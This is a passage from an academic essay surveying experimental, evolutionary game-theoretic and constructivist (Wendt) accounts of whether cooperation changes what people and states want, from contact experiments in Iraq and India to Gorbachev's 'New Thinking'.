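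The way researchers treat slow participants explains much of the disagreement. In the replications, about two-thirds of the people under time pressure missed the deadline. If the analysis includes only those who obeyed the time limits, as the original one did, people under pressure contributed about 10 points more. But the groups being compared are then no longer random. People who read and decide within ten seconds may differ from the rest, and generous people may make up their minds faster. Because so few people met the deadline, the replications also tested a fairly weak form of pressure.

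Reviews that pool many experiments disagree too. Rand's 2016 review of 51 studies found that people cooperated more when they thought less. It also covered methods such as distracting people or telling them to trust their intuition. *The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited* (Kvarven et al., 2020) pooled 82 experiments and found a smaller overall effect, which disappeared without six experiments that had told people to rely on emotion. People may take such an instruction as a hint to be kind.

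The weakness of the time-pressure evidence makes Peysakhovich and Rand's explanation less secure, but it does not undo their main finding, which came from comparing people after different experiences without hurrying anyone. Without that evidence, their claim that the habits work through intuition depends heavily on comparisons between people who did well and people who did badly on three puzzles.

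### Mixed football teams in Iraq

Outside the laboratory, people may extend a cooperative habit only to strangers who share their religion, caste or accent. According to the contact hypothesis, which the psychologist Gordon Allport set out in 1954, people become less prejudiced against another group if they meet its members as equals, cooperate with them towards a common goal and have the support of the authorities. Amateur team sports meet these conditions unusually well.

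In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (2020), Mousa tested the hypothesis among Christians whom Islamic State had driven from their homes in 2014. Many believed that their Muslim neighbours had been complicit in the attacks. She recruited 42 amateur Christian teams in two northern Iraqi cities for two-month leagues and randomly assigned each team three extra players, either all Muslim or all Christian. The Muslim players had also fled Islamic State and made up about a quarter of each mixed team.

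The Christians on mixed teams changed how they behaved within football. They were 26 percentage points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship prize, and 13 points more likely to say they would join a mixed team next season. Six months after the league ended, they were 49 points more likely to train with Muslims at least once a week. Some were still playing with their old teammates, but 15 per cent of the mixed teams had also recruited Muslims from other teams or the neighbourhood.

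Mousa detected no such change away from the pitch. She gave every player an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Muslim-majority Mosul, a forty-minute drive away, and invited all the players and their families to a mixed dinner. She also let players donate their $1 survey fee to either a Christian organisation or a neutral one. Players from mixed teams were not detectably more likely to visit the restaurant, attend the dinner or choose the neutral organisation. They did not feel more comfortable with Muslim neighbours or blame Muslim civilians less for Christian suffering, but they agreed more strongly that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions were arbitrary.

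The two kinds of behaviour also differed in how difficult they were. Driving to Mosul took time, fuel and, for many Christians, courage, while voting for a good player took almost no effort. In terms of the earlier calculations, contact might have raised the weight that players put on Muslims' welfare, but not enough to make the trip worthwhile. That explains the donation less well, because choosing the neutral charity cost the player nothing extra. A more direct explanation is that players learned something about the Muslims who played football with them and did not apply it to others. Kelman's idea of identification also fits, since the new conduct continued among footballers but did not extend to a restaurant where nobody was a teammate.

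Unlike the laboratory experiments, Mousa's varied whom people cooperated with, not whether they cooperated. Every player had to cooperate with teammates, so her results cannot show whether a season of teamwork made all the players kinder to strangers. They show that two months of cooperation with a few members of a distrusted group did little to improve how players treated strangers from that group. Players on mixed teams that reached the final were friendlier towards Muslim strangers, but Mousa could not assign success at random and treats this result as exploratory.

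### Cricket in India and the wider record

Matt Lowe found somewhat broader effects in *Types of Contact* (2021), which studied castes that lived side by side and had not recently been at war. He recruited 1,261 young men in rural north India and randomly assigned them to month-long cricket leagues or to a control group. Some players had teammates only from their own caste, while others joined mixed teams. Lowe also randomized their opponents, so he could compare the effects of playing with men from other castes and of playing against them.

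Having teammates from other castes led men to form more friendships across caste lines. It also reduced their favouritism towards their own caste by about a third when they voted on who should receive cricket rewards. In a trading exercise that Lowe ran for real gains, men from mixed teams traded more across castes and earned more. They may have done so out of self-interest, having learned that they could do business with their neighbours, rather than because they cared more about other castes. Facing more opponents from other castes generally reduced contact and trade across caste lines, so repeated meetings helped when the men needed each other to win.

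*The Contact Hypothesis Re-evaluated* (2019), a review by Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green, found only 27 studies that had assigned contact at random and measured its effects after a delay. On average, contact reduced prejudice, but the effects were substantially weaker for ethnic and racial prejudice than for prejudice against groups such as disabled people. The review also found a lack of studies on racial or ethnic prejudice among adults, and of tests showing which of Allport's conditions matter.

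One experiment shows why the comparison group matters. In *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?*, Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren (2018) studied 849 young Christian and Muslim men in Kaduna, a Nigerian city where there had been religious riots. After sixteen weeks of computer training, men from mixed classes were no less prejudiced, but they discriminated less in games with money than men from single-religion classes. The gap arose because men from the single-religion classes discriminated more than men who took no course. Cooperating only with one's own group can apparently make people discriminate more against outsiders. Mousa looked for this effect among her all-Christian teams and did not find it.

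The best evidence for a change that extends to strangers comes from studies of much longer contact. Gautam Rao's *Familiarity Does Not Breed Contempt* (2019) examined elite private schools in Delhi after the government required them to admit poor children. Wealthy pupils with poor classmates gave more to both poor and wealthy children in dictator games, which suggests a general increase in generosity or fairness. They also discriminated less against poor children when choosing partners for a relay race with a cash prize. *Interaction, Stereotypes, and Performance* (Corno, La Ferrara and Burns, 2022) studied randomly assigned roommates at a South African university. White students who lived with a Black roommate held fewer negative stereotypes of Black people and made more friends of other races.

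These pupils and students spent months or years together, while Mousa's players had one season and Peysakhovich and Rand's subjects had twenty minutes. The studies also differ in the age of the participants, the kind of contact and the history between the groups, so comparing them doesn't establish that habits turn into values if people have enough time. Schools also teach children how to behave, so a pupil in Delhi who shares more may have learned it from her classmates or from a teacher who kept telling the class to be fair.

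## How selection changes the interests found in a population

The share of a harbour's owners who care about their neighbours can also rise without any owner changing what they want. Suppose half the owners are egoists and half care about their neighbours' livelihoods. Each caring owner does well enough to train two successors, each egoist trains only one, and every successor shares their trainer's outlook. In the next generation, two-thirds of the owners care about their neighbours.

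Selection requires only that one type leaves more successors than another. Its members may have more children or attract more imitators among newcomers, or the other type may go bankrupt and leave. A researcher who surveyed the harbour once in each generation might mistake the effect of selection for a change in people's interests caused by cooperation. To rule out selection, she would have to follow the same people over time, as the Amsterdam economists did.

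### The indirect evolutionary approach

Classical evolutionary game theory links success directly to behaviour. In 1992, the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed an approach in which people choose according to their preferences, their choices determine material payoffs such as money or offspring, and those payoffs determine which preferences spread. Güth later named this the indirect evolutionary approach. He used it in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (Güth, 1995) to explain why people retaliate against those who have harmed them, even when this cannot undo the damage. He showed that people with an incentive to retaliate can have more offspring than people without one.

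In this approach, what a person wants can differ from what she earns. In the assurance game, Marit's dislike of cheating made a profit of 5 worth only 3 to her. But she would still earn 5 if she cheated, and selection depends on what she earns.

Suppose a share p of the owners are conditional cooperators with these assurance-game preferences, and the rest are egoists. They meet in random pairs for one season, and everyone can see everyone else's type. Two cooperators who trust each other keep the limit and earn 4 each. In any pair that includes an egoist, both owners overfish and earn 1 each. Cooperators therefore earn 4p + (1 − p) on average, while egoists earn 1. However rare the cooperators are, they earn more, so they spread until no egoists are left.

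If nobody can see types and cooperators keep the limit with everyone, cooperators earn 4p and egoists earn 5p + (1 − p), which is always 1 unit more.

| Share of cooperators | Cooperators' profit, types visible | Egoists' profit, types visible | Cooperators' profit, types hidden | Egoists' profit, types hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.8 | 1 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 3.7 | 1 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

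Conditional cooperators who knew their share of the population would start overfishing once egoists outnumbered them, because, as calculated earlier, they keep the limit with an unknown partner only if p is above one half. Everyone would then earn 1, and neither type's share would grow. Nearly half the owners might still want to cooperate, but they would behave exactly like egoists.

Robert Frank (1987) argued in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* that people can benefit from being visibly honest. He observed that a blush can embarrass someone by revealing a lie, but that being known as a blusher is a great advantage where people need to trust each other. Egoists would gain by learning to fake the blush. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) therefore lets the abilities to read other people's preferences and to deceive others evolve together with preferences.

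### Paying to find out whom to trust

Finding out whether someone is trustworthy usually takes effort. Güth, Kliemt and Peleg's *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust* (2000) models a population in which both trustworthiness and the practice of checking for it evolve. One player decides whether to trust another, who can then reward that trust or exploit it. Güth and colleagues treat an internalised norm as a change in preferences, so a trustworthy person in their model is one who prefers to reward trust.

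Marit and Jon each get 1 if she does not trust him. If she does, he can reward her, which gives both 4, or exploit her, which gives him 5 and her 0. When she knows nothing about a stranger, she does better to trust him if more than a quarter of people are trustworthy. Suppose she can also discover a stranger's type by giving up 0.3 units each time she has to decide. Checking is worthwhile only if between 10 and 70 per cent of people are trustworthy. Below that range she finds too few people worth trusting to make up for the 0.3 units, and above it she finds too few cheats.

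Whether trustworthy people do better than exploiters depends in turn on how many people check. Suppose trustworthy people are common enough that those who don't check trust everyone. A trustworthy person then always gets 4. An exploiter gets 5 from people who don't check and 1 from people who do, so he averages less than 4 if more than a quarter of people check.

If trustworthiness becomes very common, checking is no longer worthwhile and fewer people do it. Exploiters then prosper until checking becomes worthwhile again, and trustworthiness recovers. In this example, the population is in balance when 70 per cent of people are trustworthy and 25 per cent check. Güth and colleagues found that the population circles such a point without settling on it. The population did settle in earlier models, where people decided for themselves whether to buy information.

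How hard it is to check whether someone is trustworthy may depend on how common trustworthy people are. *Population-Dependent Costs of Detecting Trustworthiness* assumes that people gossip about whichever type is rare, which makes that type easier to recognise. This could help a trustworthy majority guard against the few cheats that remain.

### How much visibility is enough

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya gave a more general answer in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). When people can see each other's preferences, an outcome can be stable only if it gives them the highest payoff they can get by acting alike. In a single season of Marit and Jon's game, that outcome is mutual cooperation. When preferences are hidden and people meet at random, a stable outcome must be an equilibrium in material payoffs, which in this game is mutual defection.

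Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also found that even a small chance of seeing a partner's preferences can make an inefficient outcome unstable. Suppose two owners recognise each other's types in one meeting out of a hundred, and conditional cooperators keep the limit only when they recognise each other. If p is the cooperators' share of the population, they earn an average of 1 + 0.03p. Egoists earn 1, so the cooperators' share grows. Once cooperators are a majority and begin to keep the limit with owners whose type they can't recognise, they need to recognise types more often to keep egoists out. A lone egoist among them earns 5 when unrecognised and 1 when recognised, so he earns less than their 4 only if they recognise him in more than a quarter of meetings.

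The quality of the evidence matters as well as how often people receive it. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that if the evidence is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium (one in which anyone who changes strategy alone does worse) remains stable, however often people receive it. On this account, a vague impression of someone's character cannot break down mutual defection even if people have it constantly, although an unmistakable blush can do so even if it is only occasional.

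### Homo moralis

Caring types can also spread when nobody can recognise them, if they are more likely than egoists to meet other caring types. Alger and Weibull (2012) asked in *Homo Moralis* which preferences would survive under these conditions. Their answer was a type who puts weight 1 − κ on her own payoff given what her partner does, and weight κ on the payoff she would get if her partner acted as she does. She is an egoist when κ is 0, and when κ is 1 she does what would be best if everyone did it, a rule they compare to Kant's categorical imperative. Researchers have since trained AI models on the same formula.

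If Jon keeps the limit, keeping it too is worth 4 to Marit, and overfishing is worth 5(1 − κ) + κ, or 5 − 4κ. If Jon overfishes, keeping the limit is worth 4κ to her, and overfishing is worth 1. In both cases, keeping the limit is worth more to her if κ is above 1/4, the same threshold as for α.

This match between morality and care does not hold in every game. Suppose two boats meet at a narrow harbour entrance. If only one gives way, it gets 1 and the other gets 2. If both push ahead, each gets almost nothing, and if both give way, each gets nothing. In a harbour where the locals always push ahead, a visiting egoist gives way to get 1, and an altruist also gives way. A visitor with a κ of 1 reasons that if everyone gave way, nobody would get through, so she pushes ahead about half the time, which leaves both boats worse off on average. Alger and Weibull use a game with these payoffs, which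 the economist Ariel Rubinstein suggested to them.

They measure how often like meets like with an index of assortativity, σ, which is the chance that a member of a very rare type meets another of the same type. If meetings are random, σ is 0, and if each type meets only itself, σ is 1. Their main result is that selection favours a κ equal to σ. Suppose a few newcomers try a different strategy in a population of natives. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability σ and a native otherwise, so her expected payoff has the same form as the homo moralis formula, with σ in place of κ. If the natives already maximise that formula, no newcomer can do better than they do.

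In Marit's bay, suppose that types are hidden and that cooperators keep the limit with everyone. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability σ + (1 − σ)p, while an egoist meets one with probability (1 − σ)p. The cooperator earns 4σ − 1 more than the egoist, so cooperators spread if σ is above 1/4. If σ is 0.1, a homo moralis with a κ of 0.1 overfishes just as an egoist does and earns the same, so selection favors neither of them in this game.

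A σ above 1/4 is plausible in some settings. If each school teaches its own business values, σ is the chance that a graduate goes into partnership with a former schoolmate. For full siblings who take their values from their parents, σ is 1/2. If each child has only a 70 per cent chance of taking its parents' values and otherwise copies a random adult, σ falls to about 0.245, just below the 1/4 needed for cooperation in the bay.

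Alger and Weibull expect the same person to be moral in her family and quite selfish in a large anonymous market. But they take the pattern of meetings as given. Fishing together for twenty seasons does not by itself raise two owners' σ, which rises only if owners are more likely to have a partner with the same preferences.

### What repetition adds

Caring types can lose their advantage when the same pair meets repeatedly. With a δ of 7/8, any two owners who use grim trigger earn 32 each, whether they are egoists, conditional cooperators or one of each, so selection favours neither type. Repetition can secure cooperation while removing the earnings difference that would have made caring interests spread.

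Care can even put an actor at a disadvantage. If Marit keeps to the limit out of care alone, no matter what her partner does, an egoist who discovers this can take 5 every season and leave her with 0.

But egoists can also get stuck in permanent conflict. Suppose a few conditional cooperators then arrive, who start by keeping the limit and overfish only after a betrayal. They earn more on average than the egoists once they make up more than one owner in 21, which is the same level of trust an egoist needed before grim trigger was worthwhile. An egoist with more hope of finding a good partner would make the same choices as a conditional cooperator and earn the same profits, so the strategy spreads whether or not its users care about anyone.

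*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) makes a stronger case for changed interests. It reports that selection can replace purely selfish learners with learners whose aims take account of the other player's payoff. In every example studied, though, two such learners earned payoffs that two selfish players could also sustain in equilibrium. Their advantage seems to come from finding a good equilibrium that selfish learners tended to miss.

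People who care about their partner's payoff could gain more where reciprocity fails. In the experiment by Dreber and colleagues, when cooperating cost 2 units and gave the partner 3, random errors left egoists with no cooperative equilibrium. Two people who each put a weight above 2/3 on the other's payoff would have cooperated anyway and earned more than two egoists. But the same errors make it harder to tell deliberate defection from accidental defection, so an egoist could exploit caring partners for longer before they noticed.

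Conditional cooperators who trust each other also have an advantage when the last round is known, because they can keep to the limit until the end. If types are hidden, however, an egoist can pose as a cooperator and cheat near the end. *Public Good Contributions, Signalling, and the Evolution of Trust* notes that Kreps and his colleagues assumed the uncertainty about types that makes this pretence worthwhile. Selection can explain that uncertainty if it keeps some real reciprocators in a population. But Mao and colleagues' persistent cooperators earned less than the other players. If those earnings had determined who left successors, the cooperators' share would have shrunk, perhaps past the tipping point at which cooperation unravelled in the simulation.

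Choosing partners may help caring types more, because they can seek each other out. But *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that neither egoists nor people who want the highest joint payoff are sure to prevail. Egoists protect themselves from exploitation but can't always sustain the most productive arrangement. People who care only about the total may accept a bad share of it. If Marit were one of them, she would prefer an agreement that gave her 2 units and Jon 7 to one that gave them 4 each, and she would leave fewer successors as a result.

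People also usually choose partners by their record, which egoists can keep clean for selfish reasons. Güth and Kliemt (2004), in *The Evolution of Trust(worthiness) in the Net*, concluded that good conduct online survives only if people can detect trustworthiness, and that this leaves room for an organisation that tracks how users behave. They asked whether sites such as eBay would increasingly have to manage with less virtuous users. Such a site can make honest dealing profitable, but this also removes much of the difference in earnings between honest sellers and egoists who fear a bad rating.

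People repay gifts and punish unfairness even in anonymous encounters with strangers they will never meet again, which suggests that repeated dealings do not fully explain this behaviour. *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?* argues that reciprocal altruism, the theory that people help those who will help them later, can explain it only as a mistake, and that the evidence does not support that explanation. Rand's social heuristics hypothesis is more compatible with the idea that it is a mistake.

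### Parents who want children like themselves

In the models so far, a type that earns less leaves fewer successors. Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, let parents resist this. A child adopts its parent's values unless the parent fails to pass them on, in which case it copies an adult picked at random. Parents want the best for their children but judge what is best by the parents' own values, which Bisin and Verdier call imperfect empathy. For example, Marit would be sorry to see her daughter grow rich by cheating the neighbours, even if the daughter were happy.

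Raising a child to share one's values takes time and money. Parents in the majority can skip much of that effort, because a child who copies a random adult will probably turn out like them anyway. Parents in a minority have to work harder. *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission* (Bisin and Verdier, 2023) describes a simple version in which the chance that a parent's effort succeeds equals the share of people who don't hold her values multiplied by how much she minds raising a child who doesn't share them.

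Suppose parents mind having children who don't share their preferences, with a strength of 0.6 for caring parents and 0.3 for egoist parents. Their chance of passing on their preferences is this strength multiplied by the other type's share of the population. If 10 per cent of people care about others, caring parents succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, and egoist parents with probability 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03. The caring share grows until it reaches 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or two-thirds, where both kinds of parent succeed with probability 0.2. The population reaches this stable mix from almost any starting point, whereas selection by fixed differences in earnings would leave only one type.

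This calculation does not include profits, so caring people can persist even if they earn less than egoists. Bisin and Verdier found that a mixed population also survives when the two types have different numbers of children. The calculation does not include a history of cooperation either, which could change the final mix only by changing how strongly parents feel. Wendt also separates cultural from natural selection when he writes about states.

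The prediction that diversity will last depends on how parents behave and how children learn. If parents try harder to pass on their values when those values are common, the population moves towards a single type. If there are two extreme outlooks and a moderate one between them, the moderate outlook dies out when people at each extreme mind the other extreme at least twice as much as they mind the moderate outlook.

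Concern for others (α) can also vary by degree, and a child may blend the attitudes of several adults. The later survey by Bisin and Verdier describes models in which each child's trait is a weighted average of its parent's and those of other adults. If parents' influence is fixed, the differences normally disappear. A harbour split evenly between owners with an α of 0.4 and owners with an α of 0 could end with everyone at 0.2 if both groups were equally influential. All the owners would then care about their neighbours, but not enough to keep the limit for a single season.

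## How states might acquire a collective identity

Wendt points out that almost no states have died in the modern international system, so differences in survival can explain little of any change in what states want. He argues instead that what they want changes as they deal with one another. He developed this explanation in articles from 1992 and 1994 and in *Social Theory of International Politics*.

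### From a first gesture to a new interest

Wendt (1992) imagines two states that have just met. Both want to survive, and neither has any reason yet to fear or trust the other. One makes a gesture, such as advancing, retreating or laying down its arms. The other has to guess what the gesture means from what it can see and from what it would have meant by doing the same. Wendt illustrates this with the arrival of aliens. If they came in a thousand spaceships and destroyed New York, people would see this as a threat. If they came in one ship and seemed to say that they came in peace, people would probably try to reassure them. The response is itself a gesture, and after one exchange each side has tentative expectations of the other.

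Each exchange between two states reinforces some of their ideas about each other and weakens others, until their expectations settle into roles. In his 1999 book, Wendt describes three. Enemies expect each other to kill or enslave them if they can. Rivals accept each other's right to exist but may still fight over territory or advantage. Friends settle their disputes without violence and help each other against outside threats. He calls the corresponding international cultures Hobbesian, Lockean and Kantian.

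The last step leads from roles to interests. Wendt argues that actors work out what they want in light of who they think they are, rather than carrying a fixed list of interests from one situation to the next. They learn who they are partly from how others treat them, which sociologists call the "looking-glass self". States come to define themselves against those that threaten them, but can begin to identify with neighbours that show concern for their security.

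In 1992, Wendt described three kinds of states, which correspond roughly to different values of α, the weight a state puts on another's payoff. Competitive states count another's gain as their own loss (a negative α), individualistic states are indifferent to it (an α of 0), and cooperative states treat the security of each as the responsibility of all (a positive α). Cooperative states have a collective identity. In 1994, Wendt argued that such an identity could grow out of dealings between states and produce cooperation that neither neorealists nor neoliberals expect. It might also help create an "international state", a political authority that crosses borders and could weaken democracy within countries.

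The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. States that cooperate repeatedly form stable expectations about each other and about themselves.
2. When they share these expectations, each acquires a role, such as friend.
3. States come to want what their role prescribes for its own sake.
4. Their cooperation therefore outlasts the incentives that began it.

### Whether states can know what to expect

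Laboratory subjects soon learn whether a partner will reciprocate, and governments have embassies, spies and decades of records to help them judge their partners. But the neorealist John Mearsheimer argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* that states can never be fully certain of one another's intentions, and a mistake could be fatal to a state.

High stakes raise the confidence a state needs in its partner before it cooperates. In the assurance game, Marit kept the limit if she thought Jon was more likely than not to do the same, because the worst she could suffer was a season without profit. Suppose a state would lose 98 units if its partner betrayed it, while the other payoffs stayed the same. It should then cooperate only if it is more than 99 per cent sure that its partner will too.

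In *Constructing International Politics*, Wendt (1995) replied that he could not be certain of walking to class safely either. He thought the question was how likely an attack is, and that between most states it is very unlikely. The comparison is weak because a professor walking to class has police to protect him, while states do not. His 1999 examples are harder to dismiss. He wrote that it would be crazy for Norway and Sweden, or Kenya and Tanzania, to treat each other as enemies, given how much each knows about the other's past conduct.

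Dale Copeland pressed the objection further in a review essay, *The Constructivist Challenge to Structural Realism* (2000). A government can fake friendly gestures, and a sincere government may lose power to people with other aims. If a friendly neighbour has a 2 per cent chance of turning hostile each year, it has about a one in three chance of doing so within twenty years. A state has to consider this risk before it scraps weapons that would take years to replace.

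Wendt can answer that some gestures require too great a sacrifice to be worth faking. He has less to say about future governments because he deliberately set aside domestic politics, which he conceded in 1992 might shape states' interests more than their dealings with each other do. Even if Copeland is right, states' interests may have changed, since two governments may value each other's safety and still be afraid to disarm. Copeland's argument therefore casts more doubt on whether cooperation will last than on whether states have come to want something new.

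### What a role adds to an expectation

An expectation about one neighbour becomes more general when most states come to hold it. Wendt describes a tipping point at which so many states treat one another as enemies that each treats newcomers as enemies too, before learning anything about them. The role of enemy then belongs to the system, much as the office of US president outlasts each person who holds it. Roles also affect how threatening weapons seem, which is why five North Korean nuclear weapons worry the United States more than five hundred British ones.

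Wendt says that a culture of this kind "constitutes" states as enemies, rivals or friends. He means that it makes these roles logically possible, just as the practice of promising makes it possible to violate a treaty. Suganami (2002) objects in *On Wendt's philosophy* that a culture of enmity and a group of states that see one another as enemies are the same thing described in two ways. Similarly, when two people marry, one becomes a husband and the other a wife, but neither change causes the other.

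Suganami finds it plausible that a widespread belief that states are bound to be enemies would tend to make individual states think and act like enemies. The argument about cooperation needs nothing stronger than this causal claim, because the question is whether cooperation causes states to want something new.

Maja Zehfuss raised a different problem in *Constructivism and Identity* (2001). To say that a state's identity has changed, Wendt has to assume that it had one definite content before the change and another afterwards. She looked at German debates after the Cold War about sending soldiers abroad, in which politicians disagreed about what Germany's past required. If Germans disagreed about who they were, it is hard to say which identity their country had acquired.

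Wendt's partial answer is that a state has several identities at once and is more committed to some than to others. A researcher could ask which identity a state was most committed to in 1960 and which in 1990. But with several to choose from, she could always find one that fit a decision after the fact, so she would need evidence of the identity that was independent of the behaviour she wanted to explain.

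### Force, price and legitimacy

A state can also play a role without wanting what the role requires. Wendt distinguishes three degrees to which an actor may internalise a norm, which he calls force, price and legitimacy. All three can produce the same behaviour.

| Degree | Why a strong state leaves a weak neighbour alone | When it would invade |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Other states would stop it | As soon as nobody could stop it |
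| Price | Invading would cost more than it gained | When the gain exceeded the cost |
| Legitimacy | It accepts the neighbour's right to exist and does not consider invading | If it no longer accepted that right |

Force made Iraq leave Kuwait in 1991, when a coalition drove its army out. Wendt admits that force and price are hard to separate, because the threat of force is also a cost. Courts face a similar difficulty when they decide whether someone committed a crime under duress. Only legitimacy requires a state's interests to change. Kelman's category of compliance would cover much of both force and price, while Wendt's legitimacy combines what Kelman called identification and internalisation.

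How deeply states have internalised a culture does not depend on how friendly it is. Allies may behave as friends only because a stronger power makes them or because they benefit from the alliance, so fifty years of peace do not show that states care about one another. Enemies can come to value their enmity. Wendt mentions the suggestion that the American and Soviet armed forces had a common interest in prolonging the Cold War because both benefited from it. He expects any culture, including a violent one, to become harder to change as states internalise it more deeply.

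His main evidence for legitimacy is that powerful governments do not think about conquering weak ones. In 1999 he returned to the question of why the United States leaves the Bahamas alone. He granted that conquest would probably do the United States more harm than good, but he doubted that American officials had ever worked this out, and a calculation they never made cannot explain their restraint. He added that the United States had been willing to accept the burdens of conquering Native Americans, whom it did not recognise as sovereign in the same way.

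Neither point is decisive. Officials may have stopped thinking about conquest because it stopped being worthwhile long ago, much as people in Rand's account cooperate by habit without checking each case. They might reconsider if there were more to gain. The comparison with Native Americans also does not hold the potential gain constant, because the United States stood to gain a large part of a continent from them but only some small islands from the Bahamas.

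David Strang's research better supports the claim that recognition matters. Wendt reports that, since 1415, states that European powers recognised as sovereign have survived much more often than those they did not. Monaco and Singapore flourish today, although they are weaker relative to the great powers than the Aztecs and Incas were. But recognition could protect Monaco in any of the three ways. Other states might expel an invader, or make the invasion unprofitable by refusing to trade, even if none of them cared about Monaco for its own sake.

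The same ambiguity affects an example that Wendt gave in 1992. He wrote that professors have an interest in teaching and research because being a professor means treating certain situations as calling for them. He then remarked that professors who fail to do so will not get tenure. Someone who teaches well to get tenure is using teaching as a means to a secure job, which she may have wanted before she entered a university. To show that the role had changed what she wanted, an observer would have to find her still preparing her lectures carefully when she had no further reward to gain from it.

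### Whose interests change

A professor has a mind that a role can change, but it is unclear whether a state does. In 1992, Wendt called his comparison between states and people "merely suggestive" and said that a full theory would need the social psychology of groups. By 1999, he was arguing that states really are agents with intentions. He wrote that someone who said on 21 June 1941 that the German state intended to invade the Soviet Union the next day would have correctly predicted what millions of people did.

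Suganami thinks the idea that the state is a person is only a useful fiction. The fiction is useful because individuals treat the state as real and carry out its decisions, and it works best for states that are good at getting things done.

The invasion also required less than collective identity would, since Hitler's decision and an obedient army were enough. A state can presumably value its neighbour's welfare for its own sake only if people within the state do, and the president, the foreign ministry and the voters may all disagree. If voters replace a nationalist government with politicians who have always liked the neighbouring country, policy changes through selection within the state, without any individual coming to want something new.

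Wendt could reply that a decision-making process can embody a ranking of outcomes. If laws and ministries lead one government after another to weigh a neighbour's losses, the state has, in a practical sense, new interests. This reply would preserve his conclusion but somewhat weaken his explanation of how interests change. People may learn who they are from how others treat them, but a ministry cannot do so in the same way. He would have to show how years of cooperation had changed the officials or the rules they work under.

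### What pushes states towards friendship

Mearsheimer also asked what causes one set of shared ideas to replace another. Wendt agreed in 1995 that this was the real question and answered that it depends on how states have dealt with one another in the past. An aggressor is more likely to meet collective resistance, as Iraq did in the Gulf War, if other states have learned to trust one another. If they are divided or naive, the aggressor prospers and they have to become more like it.

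Mearsheimer also doubted that constructivists took evidence seriously. Wendt replied that they test their theories against the facts as other scientists do, and he cited several recent studies. He asked why so many weak states survive if anarchy is as dangerous as neorealists claim, and whether a balance of arms could explain the peace between the United States and Canada. These are fair questions for neorealists, but they do not show that anyone's interests have changed, since egoists can also keep the peace when war would not benefit them.

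Wendt discusses causes more fully in his 1999 book. He names four "master variables" that could move states from one culture to another: interdependence, common fate, homogeneity and self-restraint. Suganami summarises how these might turn rivals into friends.

States are interdependent when the outcome for each depends on what the others do, which gives even self-interested states a reason to cooperate. Wendt thinks interdependence can also change how states see themselves, if someone thinks to describe their situation as shared and governments begin to discuss what "we" should do. He considers this more likely where states have many dealings with one another, and he expects identification to spread outward from these core areas.

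Common fate means that what happens to each state depends on what happens to the group, for example because the same enemy threatens all its members. If the danger is not acute, political leaders or networks of experts may have to persuade governments that they share a common fate. Homogeneity means that states are alike, for instance in their political institutions. Wendt admits that homogeneity is not enough by itself, but it may help states see one another as members of the same group.

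None of this will help much if states fear that their partners will exploit them, which is why self-restraint matters. Suganami finds in Wendt's account three ways states can learn that others will restrain themselves. They may see others settle disputes peacefully year after year until it becomes a habit. Democracies may recognise that they are all strongly inclined to settle disputes with each other peacefully. Or one state may limit its own freedom to act first, at some risk.

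All four variables also help egoists to cooperate. Interdependence increases what states can gain by working together, and a common enemy makes quarrels between them more dangerous. States may find similar partners easier to predict and restrained partners safer to deal with. To tell a collective identity from a response to better incentives, a researcher would need a case in which the enemy disappeared or the gains shrank.

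According to Suganami, Wendt thinks that in most situations states will identify with others to different degrees, depending on who the others are and what is at stake. He does not expect them to give up their separate identities. Wendt sees limited identification even among rivals, who may help one another when an outsider threatens a member's survival but leave each state to handle conflicts within the group on its own.

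He also believes that a move towards friendship would be hard to reverse without a severe outside shock, because states would not want to lose their new rights to peace and to help with their security. But an egoistic state would be just as reluctant to lose these rights.

Suganami finds these hypotheses plausible enough to test against history, but he calls them sketches of what might happen, since Wendt does not use them to explain any particular transition. He is also uneasy that Wendt says so little about cultural differences and unequal power. Inequality makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a dominant state may be able to force its allies to behave like friends.

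### Where the unplanned process stalls

One of the two limits Wendt acknowledges is that the process is slow and unintended. Existing roles are hard to change, partly because leaders have made commitments to voters and allies that depend on those roles. He thought the United States would defend its identity as leader of anticommunist crusades more stubbornly than its identity as a promoter of human rights. He concedes that if identities change slowly enough, it may be reasonable to treat states' interests as fixed.

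The other limit, that the parties must not start out hostile, is more serious. An owner with an α of −1 never cooperates, so she never has the experience that might change her. Wendt admits that relations between the greatest powers are often hostile in this way, so the process is least likely to begin between the states that most need it. Realists can therefore say that the Western countries cooperated with one another only because they were competing with the Soviet bloc.

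### Gorbachev and deliberate change

Wendt suggests that one side can get around this obstacle by deliberately trying to change the relationship. He borrows George Herbert Mead's distinction between the "me", the part of a person defined by other people's expectations, and the "I", the part that decides how to respond to them. A role never fully determines what its holder does, so a state can in principle reconsider its role and try another. Wendt thinks this happens only when a state faces a situation that its old self-image cannot handle, and when the gains from changing are at least as great as the losses.

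Suganami argues that Wendt concedes a good deal to the individualists he criticises, because he allows actors thoughts and choices that society did not give them. On this reading, Wendt disagrees with the individualists only in degree. The concession is useful to Wendt in explaining how states might acquire a collective identity, because a state that was wholly the product of its role could never decide to change that role.

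Wendt's example is the "New Thinking" in foreign policy of Mikhail Gorbachev, the last leader of the Soviet Union, which he divides into four stages. The first was the collapse of the consensus among Soviet leaders, taken from Lenin, that capitalist and socialist states were bound to come into conflict. By the 1980s the Soviet Union could not keep up with the West economically or militarily, and its government was losing legitimacy at home. Western assurances that nobody planned to invade also made it less risky to try a new policy.

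Gorbachev then examined the old ideas critically. He rejected Lenin's view and recognised that the Soviet Union's aggressive conduct had helped keep the Cold War going.

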